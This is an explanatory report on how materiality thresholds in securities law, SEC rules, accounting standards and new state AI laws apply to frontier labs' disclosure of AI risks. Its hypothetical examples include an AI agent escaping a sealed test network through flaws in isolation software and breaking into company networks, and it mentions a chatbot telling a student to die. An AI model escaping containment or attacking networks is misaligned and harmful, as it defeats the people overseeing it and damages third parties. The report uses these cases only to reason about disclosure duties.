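# Materiality Thresholds for AI Risk Disclosure by Frontier Labs

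## Who must be told about AI risks, and what "material" means

Materiality is the test of whether a fact is important enough to a report's intended readers that a company must disclose it. The test developed in the law on selling shares, where companies must disclose what a buyer would want to know but can leave out the rest. Sustainability reporting later adopted it, and recent AI safety laws contain tests with a similar purpose, mostly under other names. All of these tests are relevant to frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models.

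A frontier lab knows of far more risks than it could usefully report. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalog compiled from 74 earlier frameworks, sorts AI risks into 24 types, ranging from discrimination to the concentration of power. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 272 experts, who gave 18 of the 24 types a better than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual. Catastrophic meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, though laws and company policies set their own figures. Each type covers particular facts, such as a test result, an engineer's warning or a near miss at a customer's site, and the lab has to decide whether to disclose each one, to whom, and how soon.

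Disclosing every risk would not help much, because long lists make the important items hard to find. For this reason, the revised European sustainability standards say that companies "shall not" report immaterial information, outside a few defined exceptions (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772*, 2026). Companies also do not all have to disclose the same risks. Saeri and colleagues describe a vision model that a hospital uses to spot skin cancer and a retailer uses to check returned goods. For the hospital, the risk is that the model works less well on darker skin, while for the retailer it is that a fraudster learns to fool the model.

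When companies decide for themselves which AI risks to disclose, though, their choices can look odd. In early 2026, the same researchers read the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination and 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals that conflict with what people want. The sample excluded several leading labs that were not publicly listed at the time, and a company may manage a risk it never mentions. Still, a gap that large is hard to explain by chance differences in wording.

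### The four parts of a threshold

A materiality threshold separates what a company must disclose from the rest of what it knows. The threshold depends on four things: whom the disclosure serves, what kind of harm counts, how large and likely the harm must be, and who makes the judgment.

How important a risk is depends on whose decision it affects. If a lab learns that its model gives wrong drug doses when people ask in one particular language, a hospital using the model in that language needs to know immediately. An investor may reasonably not care if the lab earns little in that market. American securities law uses the investor's decision as its test: a risk is material if a reasonable investor would likely consider it important in choosing whether to buy, sell or hold a security.

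Materiality depends on which harms count as well as on who reads the disclosure. A rule that counts only the lab's own losses would cover the wrong doses only if they led to lawsuits or canceled contracts, while a rule that counts injuries would cover them directly. AI safety laws tend to count injuries only on a very large scale, so a few dozen poisoned patients could fall outside both those laws and a rule based on the lab's losses.

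Materiality also depends on how large and how likely a harm is. A rule can measure size as an absolute figure or relative to the company. Under a relative measure, a harm that would be material for a small company may not be for a very big one, even though the injury to the person is the same. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched incidents in which AI systems caused harm with the warnings that the responsible companies had filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. Amazon had already warned of the relevant type of risk for 8 of 150 incidents, and Apple for 12 of 72. One possible explanation, according to the paper, is that a single incident is too small, relative to companies of that size, for an investor to care about.

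Other industries have gone further than AI on likelihood. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), regulators of nuclear power, shipping, aviation and spaceflight require or recommend specific risk thresholds, while regulators and scholars of frontier AI were only starting to discuss them at the time.

The company is the first to judge what is material, because nobody else has the facts. This is a weakness, because the people making that judgment work for the business that will suffer if the facts come out. A court or regulator may disagree, but usually later, and often only after something has gone wrong.

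### The readers and their documents

Labs write for investors, for regulators and for the public, and they use different documents for each.

| Document | Main readers | What the company does in it |
|---|---|---|
| Prospectus | People deciding whether to buy newly offered shares | It describes its business, the offer and the risks of investing. |
| Annual report | Shareholders and others who trade the shares | It gives the year's results and updates its risk factors, the statements of what makes the investment risky. |
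| Current report | The same investors | It announces an important event between its regular reports. |
| Sustainability report | Investors, business partners, unions and civil society groups | It sets out its effects on people and the environment, and related risks to itself. |
| Report to a safety authority | Government officials | It notifies them of a serious incident or summarizes its assessment of catastrophic risks, often in confidence. |
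| Model or risk report | Customers, researchers and the public | It explains what tests of a model found and which safeguards it has added. |

Listed American companies also file quarterly reports, which can update the risk factors during the year.

In practice, companies sort this information less neatly. Partnership on AI's *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (2025) covers the formal reports of 25 large technology companies and 25 large companies from other industries. Many financial reports mentioned effects on people, and many sustainability reports discussed the business value of AI at length. A more serious problem is that the formal reports left out test findings that companies had published elsewhere. Some companies publish model cards or system cards, which describe how a model performed in tests. Their formal reports sometimes mentioned that the cards exist,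 but a shareholder who read only the annual report would not learn the results.

The state laws also differ in timing. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, describe what New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act will require of frontier developers. A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a model. It must also send officials a confidential summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. It must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's law allows 15 days for such reports. Connecticut requires large frontier developers to give their own officers and directors a quarterly summary of employees' anonymized reports of catastrophic risk.

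Much of this reporting never reaches the public. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities, but doesn't require them to tell the people who use the systems or are affected by them.

### Financial, impact and double materiality

Financial materiality depends on how important a matter is to investors and lenders. Impact materiality depends on the company's effects on people, society and the environment, whether or not these cost the company anything. Under double materiality, despite the name, a company must report a matter that is material in either sense. EFRAG's *ESRS 1* (2026), the general part of the European standards, states that impacts can be material on their own.

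The materiality tests can give different results for the same event. In November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, which threatened their revenue and, with it, press freedom. Allmendinger and colleagues checked the annual reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, filed before and after, and found no risk of that type in either. If the episode cost Alphabet nothing that an investor would notice, the company could leave it out under financial materiality, but it would be a strong candidate for disclosure under impact materiality and therefore under double materiality. The lack of disclosure is consistent with that assumption but does not prove it, because the researchers could see only what Alphabet disclosed, not its costs.

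Conversely, a chip shortage that delays a lab's next model may matter a great deal to its shareholders and hurt nobody else. But the tests often give the same result. In the same month as the Turkish episode, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet's reports did disclose that type of risk both before and after the event. Harm to an identifiable person can lead to a lawsuit, a risk that investors understand.

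Defenders of financial materiality argue that harm to others eventually returns to the company as fines, litigation or lost revenue, so a test written for investors will catch it in time. EFRAG accepts part of this argument, since it recognizes that an impact may become financially material later. The dispute is over harms that never affect the company financially.

Financial materiality seems to miss many AI harms. Allmendinger and colleagues compared company filings from before and after 1,901 incidents. Companies had disclosed the type of risk, either before or after the incident, for 67% of system failures, meaning errors, breakdowns and attacks on the AI system. For damage to social systems, such as disinformation or concentrated power, the figure was 2%. The 67% is if anything too high, because the researchers counted a general warning about the right type of risk as disclosure. They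 argue that companies disclose social harms less often because a harm spread over the whole public rarely gives any one person a claim against the company. If that is right, which harms are financially material depends heavily on other laws. A new fine for a public harm, for example, would make that harm matter to investors without changing the definition of materiality.

### Risks, incidents and capability findings

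Labs have three kinds of facts to disclose, and a threshold that suits one can fail badly for another. A standing risk is a harm that might happen at any time while the business operates. An incident is a harmful event that has already happened. A capability finding is a test result showing that a model can do something dangerous, even if nobody has used it that way yet.

Suppose a lab sells an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. The possibility that the agent will break into somebody's network is a standing risk. If the agent breaks into a well-defended practice network during a test, with no human help, that is a capability finding. If it breaks into a real company's network, that is an incident.

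For the standing risk, the lab must weigh how likely the break-in is and how much damage it would do. This risk has no date, so it belongs in regularly scheduled documents. Once the break-in has happened, its likelihood no longer matters, only how bad it was and how fast the lab must report it. Safety laws therefore set deadlines for reporting incidents. Companies often fail to reflect this change in their investor filings. Allmendinger and colleagues found 845 incidents where the company had disclosed that type of risk both before and after the incident. In 378 of them, the company left the relevant passage unchanged, and in another 368 it changed the wording without adding anything about that risk. Describing a danger as hypothetical after it has happened can mislead investors, though the researchers say they measured missing disclosure, not breaches of the law.

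Capability findings are the hardest of the three. The result is known, within the limits of the test, but the harm is still hypothetical, and its likelihood depends on who gets hold of the model and whether the safeguards work. Past frequencies offer little guidance because, as Saeri and colleagues point out, many AI risks have not yet materialized. One response is to use a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance at which the lab must act. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* distinguishes this from a risk threshold. The distinction matters for disclosure because a lab can establish that its model has crossed a capability threshold without knowing the probability that anyone will be hurt. Labs set capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them.

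Whether the lab must then report the finding outside the company depends on the disclosure trigger, which is the event, finding or number that starts a duty to report. New York's public transparency report is due when the model is deployed. If the lab keeps the model for its own use, that report never comes due, and officials may learn of the finding only through the confidential quarterly summary.

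### Why late 2026 matters

Until recently, investor disclosure requirements hardly applied to several leading labs because they were private companies. Of the 9,001 AI incidents since 2016 that Allmendinger and colleagues collected from public databases, 6,771 involved no company registered with the SEC. OpenAI accounted for more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet, and Anthropic also ranked high.

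Frontier labs are starting to go public. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The company raised a record $81.3 billion, passing the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. OpenAI has also filed confidentially for a share offering, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. The SEC has declined to write disclosure rules specific to AI, so companies must apply the ordinary investor test to AI risks. That test applies even to a prospectus like Anthropic's, in which the company warns that its own technology could put humanity at risk, as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

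New York's act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the revised European sustainability standards apply to financial years starting on or after that date. A lab may soon have to describe the same event to shareholders, a state office and the public, under different tests and on different dates, and lawyers will compare the versions.

In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company, struck a pedestrian in California and dragged her roughly 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. Cruise was required to tell federal and state regulators what had happened, but the public got the full story only after California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's permit. Investors sued, and in March 2025, as Pao and colleagues recount, a federal court in Michigan compared the company's public statements with the regulatory record and allowed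 key claims to go forward.

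## The reasonable-investor test in American law

The American definition of materiality comes from a dispute over a shareholder vote. In 1969 National Industries bought 34% of TSC Industries, put five of its own people on TSC's ten-member board, and then offered its own securities in exchange for the rest of the company. TSC's shareholders approved the deal after reading a proxy statement, the document in which a company asks shareholders for their votes. One shareholder sued, arguing that the statement had left out signs of how much control National already had over TSC.

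The U.S. Supreme Court set the test in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). The lower court had treated any fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The justices thought this set the bar too low, because managers afraid of being sued would bury shareholders in trivia. For a fact to be material, they required "a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important". A suing shareholder doesn't have to prove that the missing fact would have changed anyone's vote. It is enough that the fact would probably have carried real weight in the decision or, as the Court also put it, significantly altered the "total mix" of information available.

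The outcome shows how the total mix works. TSC's proxy statement omitted that National's president chaired TSC's board, but it disclosed the 34% stake, the five directors and their jobs at National, so a reader already knew that National had a good deal of influence. The Court refused to rule without a trial that the omission was material. It added in a footnote that no trial would have been needed if the statement had also omitted the stake and the five directors, because it would then plainly have been misleading.

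A fact can lose its importance once similar facts are public. A frontier lab that has described a worrying test result in a system card could argue that its annual report need not repeat the result. The argument's success would depend on whether investors can be expected to read system cards, and the Supreme Court left such judgments mostly to juries.

### Weighing probability against magnitude

The TSC definition is fairly easy to apply to something that has already happened. For events that may never happen, courts use the probability-magnitude test, which weighs an event's likelihood against its size. The test dates to *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Co.* (1968), a case from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York.

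In November 1963 the Texas Gulf Sulphur Company drilled an exploratory hole near Timmins, Ontario, and found copper and zinc along about 600 feet of the core. The president ordered the exploration team to keep quiet while the company bought the surrounding land. The team hid the hole and drilled a second one where it expected to find nothing. Over the next four and a half months, insiders and people they had allegedly tipped off increased their holdings from 1,135 shares to 8,235 and bought 12,300 call options, which gain value when a share price rises. The share price rose from about $17 when drilling began to $58 in May 1964, a month after the company announced a major discovery.

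The trial judge thought the first hole too remote from a working mine to be material, and the defendants' experts agreed that one drill core does not prove an ore body. The appeals court instead held that materiality depends on balancing the probability of an event against its expected magnitude, in light of everything else the company does. The chance of a mine was more than marginal and the mine would be enormous, so the drilling result was material months before anyone could show that the mine existed. The court also held that the reasonable investor need not be a cautious one, since speculators deserve the same protection.

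The court found its best evidence of materiality in the insiders' own trades. Some of the buyers had never owned the company's shares or options before. A plaintiff could use the same reasoning against a lab whose executives sold shares soon after an alarming internal test, even if those executives maintained in court that the result had meant little.

Twenty years later, the U.S. Supreme Court endorsed the balancing method for mergers in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, which made materials for the steel industry, began discussing a merger with Combustion Engineering in September 1976. It publicly denied any negotiations in October 1977, and twice in 1978 it said it knew of no reason for the heavy trading in its shares. In December 1978 its board accepted an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main rule against securities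 fraud.

Basic argued that merger talks are immaterial until the two sides agree on price and structure. The Court acknowledged that this rule would be easy to follow, but rejected it because investors may care about a deal much earlier and can understand that talks often fail. Courts should judge probability by how serious the companies' leaders are about the deal, as shown by board resolutions, instructions to bankers, and negotiations between the principals. They should judge magnitude by the size of the companies and the premium over the market price. Being bought is the most important thing that can happen to a small company, so even unpromising talks may be material.

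Suppose a company's shares trade at $40 and a buyer is considering an offer of $60. If the talks fail, the price stays at $40. The possible gain of $20 a share, multiplied by the probability of a deal, is roughly what the information is worth to a shareholder.

| What the company knows | Probability | Gain per share | Probability × gain | As a share of the $40 price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two chief executives have had a first conversation about a merger | 5% | $20 | $1.00 | 2.5% |
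| The board has hired bankers to negotiate the merger | 30% | $20 | $6.00 | 15% |
| The two sides have agreed on the merger's price and structure | 80% | $20 | $16.00 | 40% |
| A buyer has nearly agreed to pay well for a spare warehouse | 80% | $0.40 | $0.32 | 0.8% |

The rule Basic wanted would have let the company deny the talks even after hiring bankers, when the information was worth 15% of the share price. The warehouse sale is as likely as the merger in its final stage, yet it matters less than the first conversation about the merger. The value of the information also depends on what the market already believes. If rumors have led traders to expect a 10% chance of a merger, the shares already trade at $42. Learning that the real chance is 30% would then add $4, not $6.

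Courts don't require this arithmetic. In *Basic*, the justices quoted an advisory committee that had warned the SEC against turning materiality into a numerical formula. Accountants and lawyers use percentage rules of thumb, but none of them is decisive in court. A court could find the 2.5% in the first row either material or immaterial.

The method is also harder to apply to an AI accident than to a merger. The Court said it was not addressing other kinds of speculative information, such as earnings forecasts. A court can infer how likely a merger was from board minutes and bankers' letters. For a harm that nobody intends, it would have to rely on test results and expert opinion, which may disagree widely. The size of a catastrophic harm raises a further problem, since shareholders can lose no more than they invested.

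### Weak early evidence

The first signs of danger are often too few to support a statistical conclusion. According to The New York Times, investors alleged that three medical professionals and researchers had told Matrixx Initiatives of more than 10 patients who lost their sense of smell after using its cold remedy, Zicam. HBW Insight (2011) reported that Matrixx forecast growth of 50% and later 80%, even after learning of a researcher's presentation that linked Zicam to loss of smell.

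Matrixx argued that reports of side effects cannot be material until they are statistically significant, meaning numerous enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Duty to Disclose to Shareholders*, the trial court accepted this argument, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected it. In *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court justices unanimously sided with the investors. They reasoned that doctors and drug regulators regularly act on evidence that falls short of statistical significance, and a reasonable investor might do the same. The ruling let the lawsuit continue but did not establish that Zicam had harmed anyone.

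The Court also declined to treat every complaint as material. Companies receive reports of side effects all the time, and a patient falling ill after taking a drug doesn't show that the drug was responsible. Materiality requires "something more", which can come from the source, content and context of the reports. In this case the reports came from medical experts and pointed to a plausible causal link, and the product was important to the company.

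The ruling suggests that an AI lab could not dismiss a finding just because it had occurred only a few times. Suppose a lab runs a new agent 500 times in a sealed test network and it escapes three times, while the previous model escaped once in 500 runs. The difference is far from statistically significant. But if the logs show that the new agent found an unknown flaw in the isolation software each time, engineers would take the three escapes seriously, and an investor might too.

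The lab could reasonably reply that testers deliberately try to provoke bad behavior, often with some safeguards switched off, so an escape during a test is weaker evidence of future harm than a patient's injury. Materiality would therefore depend heavily on how realistic the test was, whether the lab had already fixed the flaw, and how much of its revenue depended on the model. Under *Matrixx*, the lab could not avoid these questions by pointing to a small sample. But the decision does not make the danger material if only outsiders are likely to suffer and the share price would not move.

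### When a company may stay silent

A company may lawfully keep some material facts to itself. The Court noted in *Basic* that silence is not misleading under Rule 10b-5 unless the company has a duty to disclose. Companies can therefore control what they must disclose under the rule, as Justice Sotomayor wrote in *Matrixx*, "by controlling what they say to the market".

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024) involved a company that owned a business storing a heavy fuel oil with about 3% sulfur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency capped sulfur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020, but Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil had declined, and its share price fell 41%.

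Moab, an investor, argued that Macquarie had broken Item 303 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for the parts of a filing outside the financial statements. Item 303 requires companies to disclose known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on their results. The Court unanimously held that breaking this rule is not enough for a private lawsuit under the part of Rule 10b-5 that Moab used. That part covers lies and half-truths (accurate statements that leave out a critical qualification), but not pure omissions, where a company says nothing on the subject.

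If the lab whose agent escaped from a test network has never told investors anything about containment, they probably can't sue over its silence under this part of the rule. But if the lab tells them a month after the escape that it tests its models in securely isolated systems, leaving out the escape could make that statement a half-truth. The law therefore gives labs a reason to say less about safety, or to say it more vaguely.

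It is uncertain how vague a lab can safely be. Kramer Levin's *Supreme Court Resolves Circuit Split and Holds Pure Omissions Outside Reach of Section 10(b) Liability* notes that the Court gave no guidance on what counts as a statement or when a half-truth becomes misleading. The Court also left open whether investors could challenge pure omissions under the parts of Rule 10b-5 that cover fraudulent schemes.

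The SEC can enforce its own disclosure rules even when a company has said nothing misleading, though whether it does depends on the agency's priorities. Investors can also sue under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 if a registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, leaves out a material fact that the rules require. They don't have to show that the omission made any statement misleading. A lab that has just gone public is therefore more exposed to lawsuits over omissions from its prospectus than over similar omissions from its later annual and quarterly reports.

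### Risk factors that describe the past as a possibility

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, as amended by the SEC in 2020, requires a company to discuss the material factors that make an investment in it speculative or risky, and to explain concisely how each one affects the company or its securities. Risks that could apply to any business go at the end under a separate heading. If the discussion is longer than 15 pages, the company must add a summary of up to two pages. Larger companies must also disclose material changes to their risk factors in quarterly reports.

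Item 105 does not require a company to estimate how likely a risk is, put a dollar figure on it or publish the tests behind it. A lab can therefore warn that its models might help someone carry out a cyberattack without revealing how often they succeeded at one in tests. But the lab takes a risk if it says something "might" happen when it already has.

In 2018, Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data for about three years. Its parent company, Alphabet, then filed two quarterly reports stating that its risk factors had not materially changed. Those risk factors described security failures as things that could happen. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed investors to sue over the reports, reasoning that a warning about a possible event can mislead if the event has already occurred. Google had fixed the flaw before Alphabet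 filed the reports, but this did not persuade the court that the flaw was immaterial.

*In re Facebook* (2023) went further. Facebook's annual report for 2016 had warned that outsiders could misuse its users' data and that this could damage its business. Investors alleged that the company already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had misused such data. Facebook replied that the damage had not yet happened. The majority held that describing the misuse as hypothetical could mislead investors even if nobody yet knew how much damage would follow. One judge dissented on this point. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision and heard arguments in November 2024, but dismissed the case later that month without ruling on it.

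The Sixth Circuit reads risk factors differently. In *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015), it treated them as warnings about the future that a reasonable investor would not take as a report on the past. The Ninth Circuit's view matters more for frontier labs because that court covers California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based.

Under that view, a lab whose agent has broken into a real company's network takes a legal risk if it tells investors only that its agents could do so. Leaving a risk passage unchanged after an incident, a habit that Allmendinger and colleagues documented, is therefore legally risky as well as unhelpful. The past event must still be material, so a lab does not have to list every minor failure.

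A break-in that happens only in a test is harder to classify. The lab can argue that it warned of an attack on a real victim, and that no such attack has occurred. Investors could answer, relying on *Facebook*, that the lab presented the agent's ability to attack as uncertain when it already knew the agent could do it. Neither Ninth Circuit case involved a test, so a court would have to decide how far their reasoning extends.

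### The dispute over a separate AI rule

On December 4, 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended guidance on AI disclosure for all listed companies. Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the proposal. Companies would define what they mean by artificial intelligence and disclose how their boards oversee its use, if at all. Where material, they would also report separately on how AI affects their internal operations and their customers. The committee wanted the SEC to add these disclosures to existing parts of Regulation S-K and suggested giving companies up to a year to prepare.

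The committee based its case on inconsistency in companies' disclosures. According to the figures it cited, 60% of S&P 500 companies regard AI as a material risk, but only 40% provide AI-related disclosures and 15% describe board oversight. Taken literally, these figures would mean that at least a fifth of S&P 500 companies were omitting a risk they considered material, which Item 105 already forbids. Different definitions of an AI disclosure probably explain part of the gap, and the committee also complained about the lack of a shared definition.

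At least one member voted no. The D&O Diary, a blog on the legal liability of company directors, reports that this member worried the recommendations ran directly against the SEC's direction. The agency's chair, Paul Atkins, had just told the meeting that the SEC should resist writing special requirements for "every 'new thing' that affects a business", and that existing rules already require companies to report on AI if the information is material, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025).

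Commissioner Hester Peirce raised two further objections. Companies' disclosures may differ because they use AI in different ways. A requirement to describe board oversight could also push companies to set up a committee they don't need, just to have something to report.

Supporters of a separate rule can reply that investors cannot tell real differences between companies from differences in wording. A bank that describes its old credit-scoring formula as AI will look more exposed than a competitor that reserves the term for chatbots. The committee also found that unclear standards lead some companies to exaggerate their use of AI and others to play it down. Lawsuits can correct some of this, but only after investors have lost money, and the resulting rulings address particular sentences without setting a common format.

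The committee has the better argument on definitions. Requiring a company to explain what it means by AI imposes little burden and makes its other AI disclosures easier to interpret. Peirce's point about board oversight is more persuasive, because a board committee that exists mainly for the annual report gives investors little information about how well anyone manages the risk.

However, the proposal would have changed disclosure of frontier models' dangers less than the dispute suggests. The committee was mainly concerned with companies that use AI, such as an airline that sets prices with it. The D&O Diary criticized the recommendations for not expressly requiring companies to disclose the risks of using AI or the effects of its use by competitors, customers and suppliers. Since companies would report the effects of AI only "if material", what a lab had to reveal about a dangerous capability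 would still depend on the ordinary reasonable-investor test.

The SEC has since moved toward shorter disclosures. On January 13, 2026, Atkins ordered a review of all of Regulation S-K, citing the *TSC* decision's warning about an avalanche of trivial information, and invited comments until April 13, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Launches Comprehensive Review to Reform Regulation S-K* (2026). In February, Atkins and James Moloney, who heads the SEC division that reviews company filings, criticized risk factors as too long and defensive. Jones Day's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026) reports that their ideas include a standard set of baseline risks and a safe harbor that would protect companies from some lawsuits if they keep their risk factors short.

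Standard wording for common risks could make a lab's specific warnings easier to find. A safe harbor could make them harder to find if it protected a lab that kept describing an incident as a possibility after it had happened. This protection would weaken the *Alphabet* and *Facebook* rulings, which give companies one of their stronger reasons to update a warning.

*SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting* (Cahill, 2026) summarizes a broader set of changes that the SEC proposed in May 2026. The rules would let companies report twice a year instead of every quarter. They would also replace the SEC's five categories of filers with two, separated by a $2 billion threshold, and give filers in the lower category broader relief from its requirements. The comment periods had closed by September 1, but the SEC had not yet adopted the rules. Lawyers widely expected it to do so soon.

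The change in reporting frequency could matter to investors in a frontier lab, because a lab that switched could have fewer scheduled occasions each year to revise a warning that a new model had made out of date. The smallest listed companies can already leave risk factors out of their annual reports, and extending that exemption to the whole lower category would free many more from Item 105's yearly discussion. This relief matters less for the largest labs. By size alone, Anthropic would be far above the threshold after its record share offering. The companies most likely to benefit are smaller ones, including some that build products on the labs' models.

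## Dollar, percentage and likelihood cut-offs

The reasonable-investor test contains no numbers, which makes it hard to apply to hundreds of small items at the end of a financial year. Accountants have therefore adopted a percentage rule of thumb, and the SEC has written dollar amounts and percentages into some of its rules. Other rules sort uncertain events by likelihood, using words such as "probable" and "remote".

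### The 5% rule of thumb

Accountants often treat an error in financial statements as immaterial if it changes the relevant figure, typically net income, by less than 5%. According to FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure*, SEC chairman Arthur Levitt complained in the late 1990s that some companies abused this practice by deliberately recording errors below a percentage ceiling, then excusing them as too small to matter.

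The SEC's staff responded with guidance built around an example. A company's mistakes overstate its net income by 4%, and its managers and auditor want to leave them uncorrected because no item is off by more than 5%. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) allows them to use the percentage as a first step but not to rely on it alone. A small error may well be material if:

- it concerns an item that the company can measure precisely, rather than a rough estimate;
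- it masks a change in earnings or another trend;
- it hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations;
- it turns a loss into a profit, or the reverse;
- it concerns a part of the business that the company has called important;
- it affects whether the company complies with regulations;
- it affects whether the company complies with a loan agreement or other contract;
- it increases managers' pay, for example by triggering a bonus;
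- it conceals an unlawful transaction.

The list is not exhaustive. The company must also consider the combined effect of several small errors, and any strong market reaction it expects.

The bulletin states the staff's views and is not a binding rule, but courts have relied on it. In *Litwin v. Blackstone* (2011), investors claimed that the investment firm's prospectus left out bad news about some of its holdings. The trial judge dismissed the case partly because the sums were below 5%. The Second Circuit revived it, reasoning that a small amount can be material if it affects a particularly important part of the business. A newly listed lab could face the same argument over a problem with its main model.

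Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024) reports that legal and accounting experts told an SEC advisory committee that the guidance still worked well. But companies have considerable freedom. Managers often judge even errors of more than 5% immaterial, arguing that earnings were unusually low that year, and the SEC generally defers to them.

The bulletin offers little help with AI accidents. It deals with errors in financial statements, and a footnote leaves open whether events can matter to investors for non-financial reasons. Another footnote could even work against disclosure, because it says that the less precisely a company can estimate an amount, the larger the deviation it may treat as immaterial. The footnote gives liabilities from lawsuits as an example, and liabilities from a new kind of AI accident would be among the hardest to estimate.

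### Cut-offs in the SEC's disclosure rules

Item 103 of Regulation S-K requires companies to describe material lawsuits that are not routine. According to the text on FindLaw, a company may generally leave out a case that is mainly a claim for damages of no more than 10% of its current assets. Current assets are cash and whatever the company expects to turn into cash within about a year. If Anthropic kept the $81.3 billion from its share offering in cash, its 10% threshold would rise by about $8.1 billion.

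Companies must add together cases that raise largely the same issues, so a lab facing 40 similar suits over a chatbot's medical advice could not test each one against the cut-off separately. But companies can leave out negligence claims of a kind their business ordinarily produces. A lab whose products often hurt people in the same way could argue that the resulting lawsuits had become ordinary and could be left out.

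The rule is stricter about pollution. If a government is a party to an environmental case that could lead to a fine, the company must disclose the case unless it reasonably expects to pay less than $300,000. A company may choose a higher threshold if it discloses the choice and would still report every material case. The maximum is $1 million or 1% of current assets, whichever is lower, so it is $1 million for any company with more than $100 million in current assets. Sidley's *SEC Proposes to Update Disclosures Required by Regulation S-K* (2019) explains that the SEC proposed tripling the original threshold of $100,000, set in 1982, to account for inflation. The change took effect in 2020.

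Item 103's dollar threshold for environmental cases has no equivalent for AI safety. If a state seeks a $2 million fine from a frontier lab because a data center's generators polluted the air, the lab must disclose the case. If the state seeks the same fine because the lab hid a dangerous test result, the lab has to disclose the case only if it is material.

Item 404 covers deals with insiders, such as directors, executives, large shareholders and their close relatives. A company must disclose a deal worth more than $120,000 if the insider has a material interest in it. The figure does not rise with company size, so a lab worth over a trillion dollars must report a $130,000 consulting contract with its chief executive's brother. *SEC Soliciting Comments On Potential Deregulation Of Public Company Disclosures* (Wang, 2026) reports that Commissioner Mark Uyeda has suggested raising the figure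 to bring it closer to materiality. Some smaller companies have a lower threshold, which the SEC proposed to abolish in May 2026 (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

The SEC's 2024 climate rule contains two 1% tests for costs from severe weather and other natural conditions. A company would disclose expenses and losses if they totaled at least 1% of its pre-tax income or loss and at least $100,000. It would disclose capitalized costs (spending recorded as an asset) and certain other charges if they totaled at least 1% of shareholders' equity and at least $500,000. Under the first test, a company with pre-tax income of $10 billion would disclose expenses and losses of $100 million or more.

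No company has had to apply these tests. The SEC approved the rule by three votes to two in March 2024, paused it a month later, and stopped defending it in court in March 2025. On May 29, 2026, it proposed to rescind it entirely. The SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) argues that the rule exceeded the agency's authority and conflicted with an approach based on what is material to each company. Comments were due by August 3, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *SEC’s Recission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026). The SEC had announced no final decision by early December. Given its view of climate disclosure, the SEC is unlikely to adopt a 1% test for damage caused by AI.

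### Cut-offs based on likelihood

Under ASC 450, the American accounting standard for loss contingencies, companies classify possible losses by likelihood before they consider size. A loss contingency is an existing situation that may lead to a loss, such as a pending lawsuit.

| Likelihood | Meaning in ASC 450 | What the company must do if the amount is material |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | The event is likely to occur. | It records the loss in its accounts if it can reasonably estimate the amount. |
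| Reasonably possible | The chance is more than remote but less than likely. | It describes the situation in the notes and estimates the possible loss, or states that it cannot. |
| Remote | The chance is slight. | It generally does nothing. |

The standard gives no percentages, but accountants often treat a chance of 70% or more as probable and a chance below about 10% as remote.

Suppose a lab is defending two lawsuits. Its lawyers estimate a 75% chance of paying $40 million in the first and a 2% chance of paying $30 billion in the second. The expected loss is $30 million for the first case and $600 million for the second. Yet under ASC 450, the lab records a loss for the first case and can leave the second out of its accounts entirely, because the size of a remote loss usually makes no difference. Under the probability-magnitude test, the lab would weigh the $30 billion against the 2%.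 It may still have to mention the second case under Item 103 or in its risk factors, which have no separate likelihood threshold.

Accounting rules make an exception for guarantees. A company that has promised to pay someone else's debt must disclose the promise even if it will almost certainly never have to pay. Standard-setters have therefore accepted that investors sometimes need to know about remote losses.

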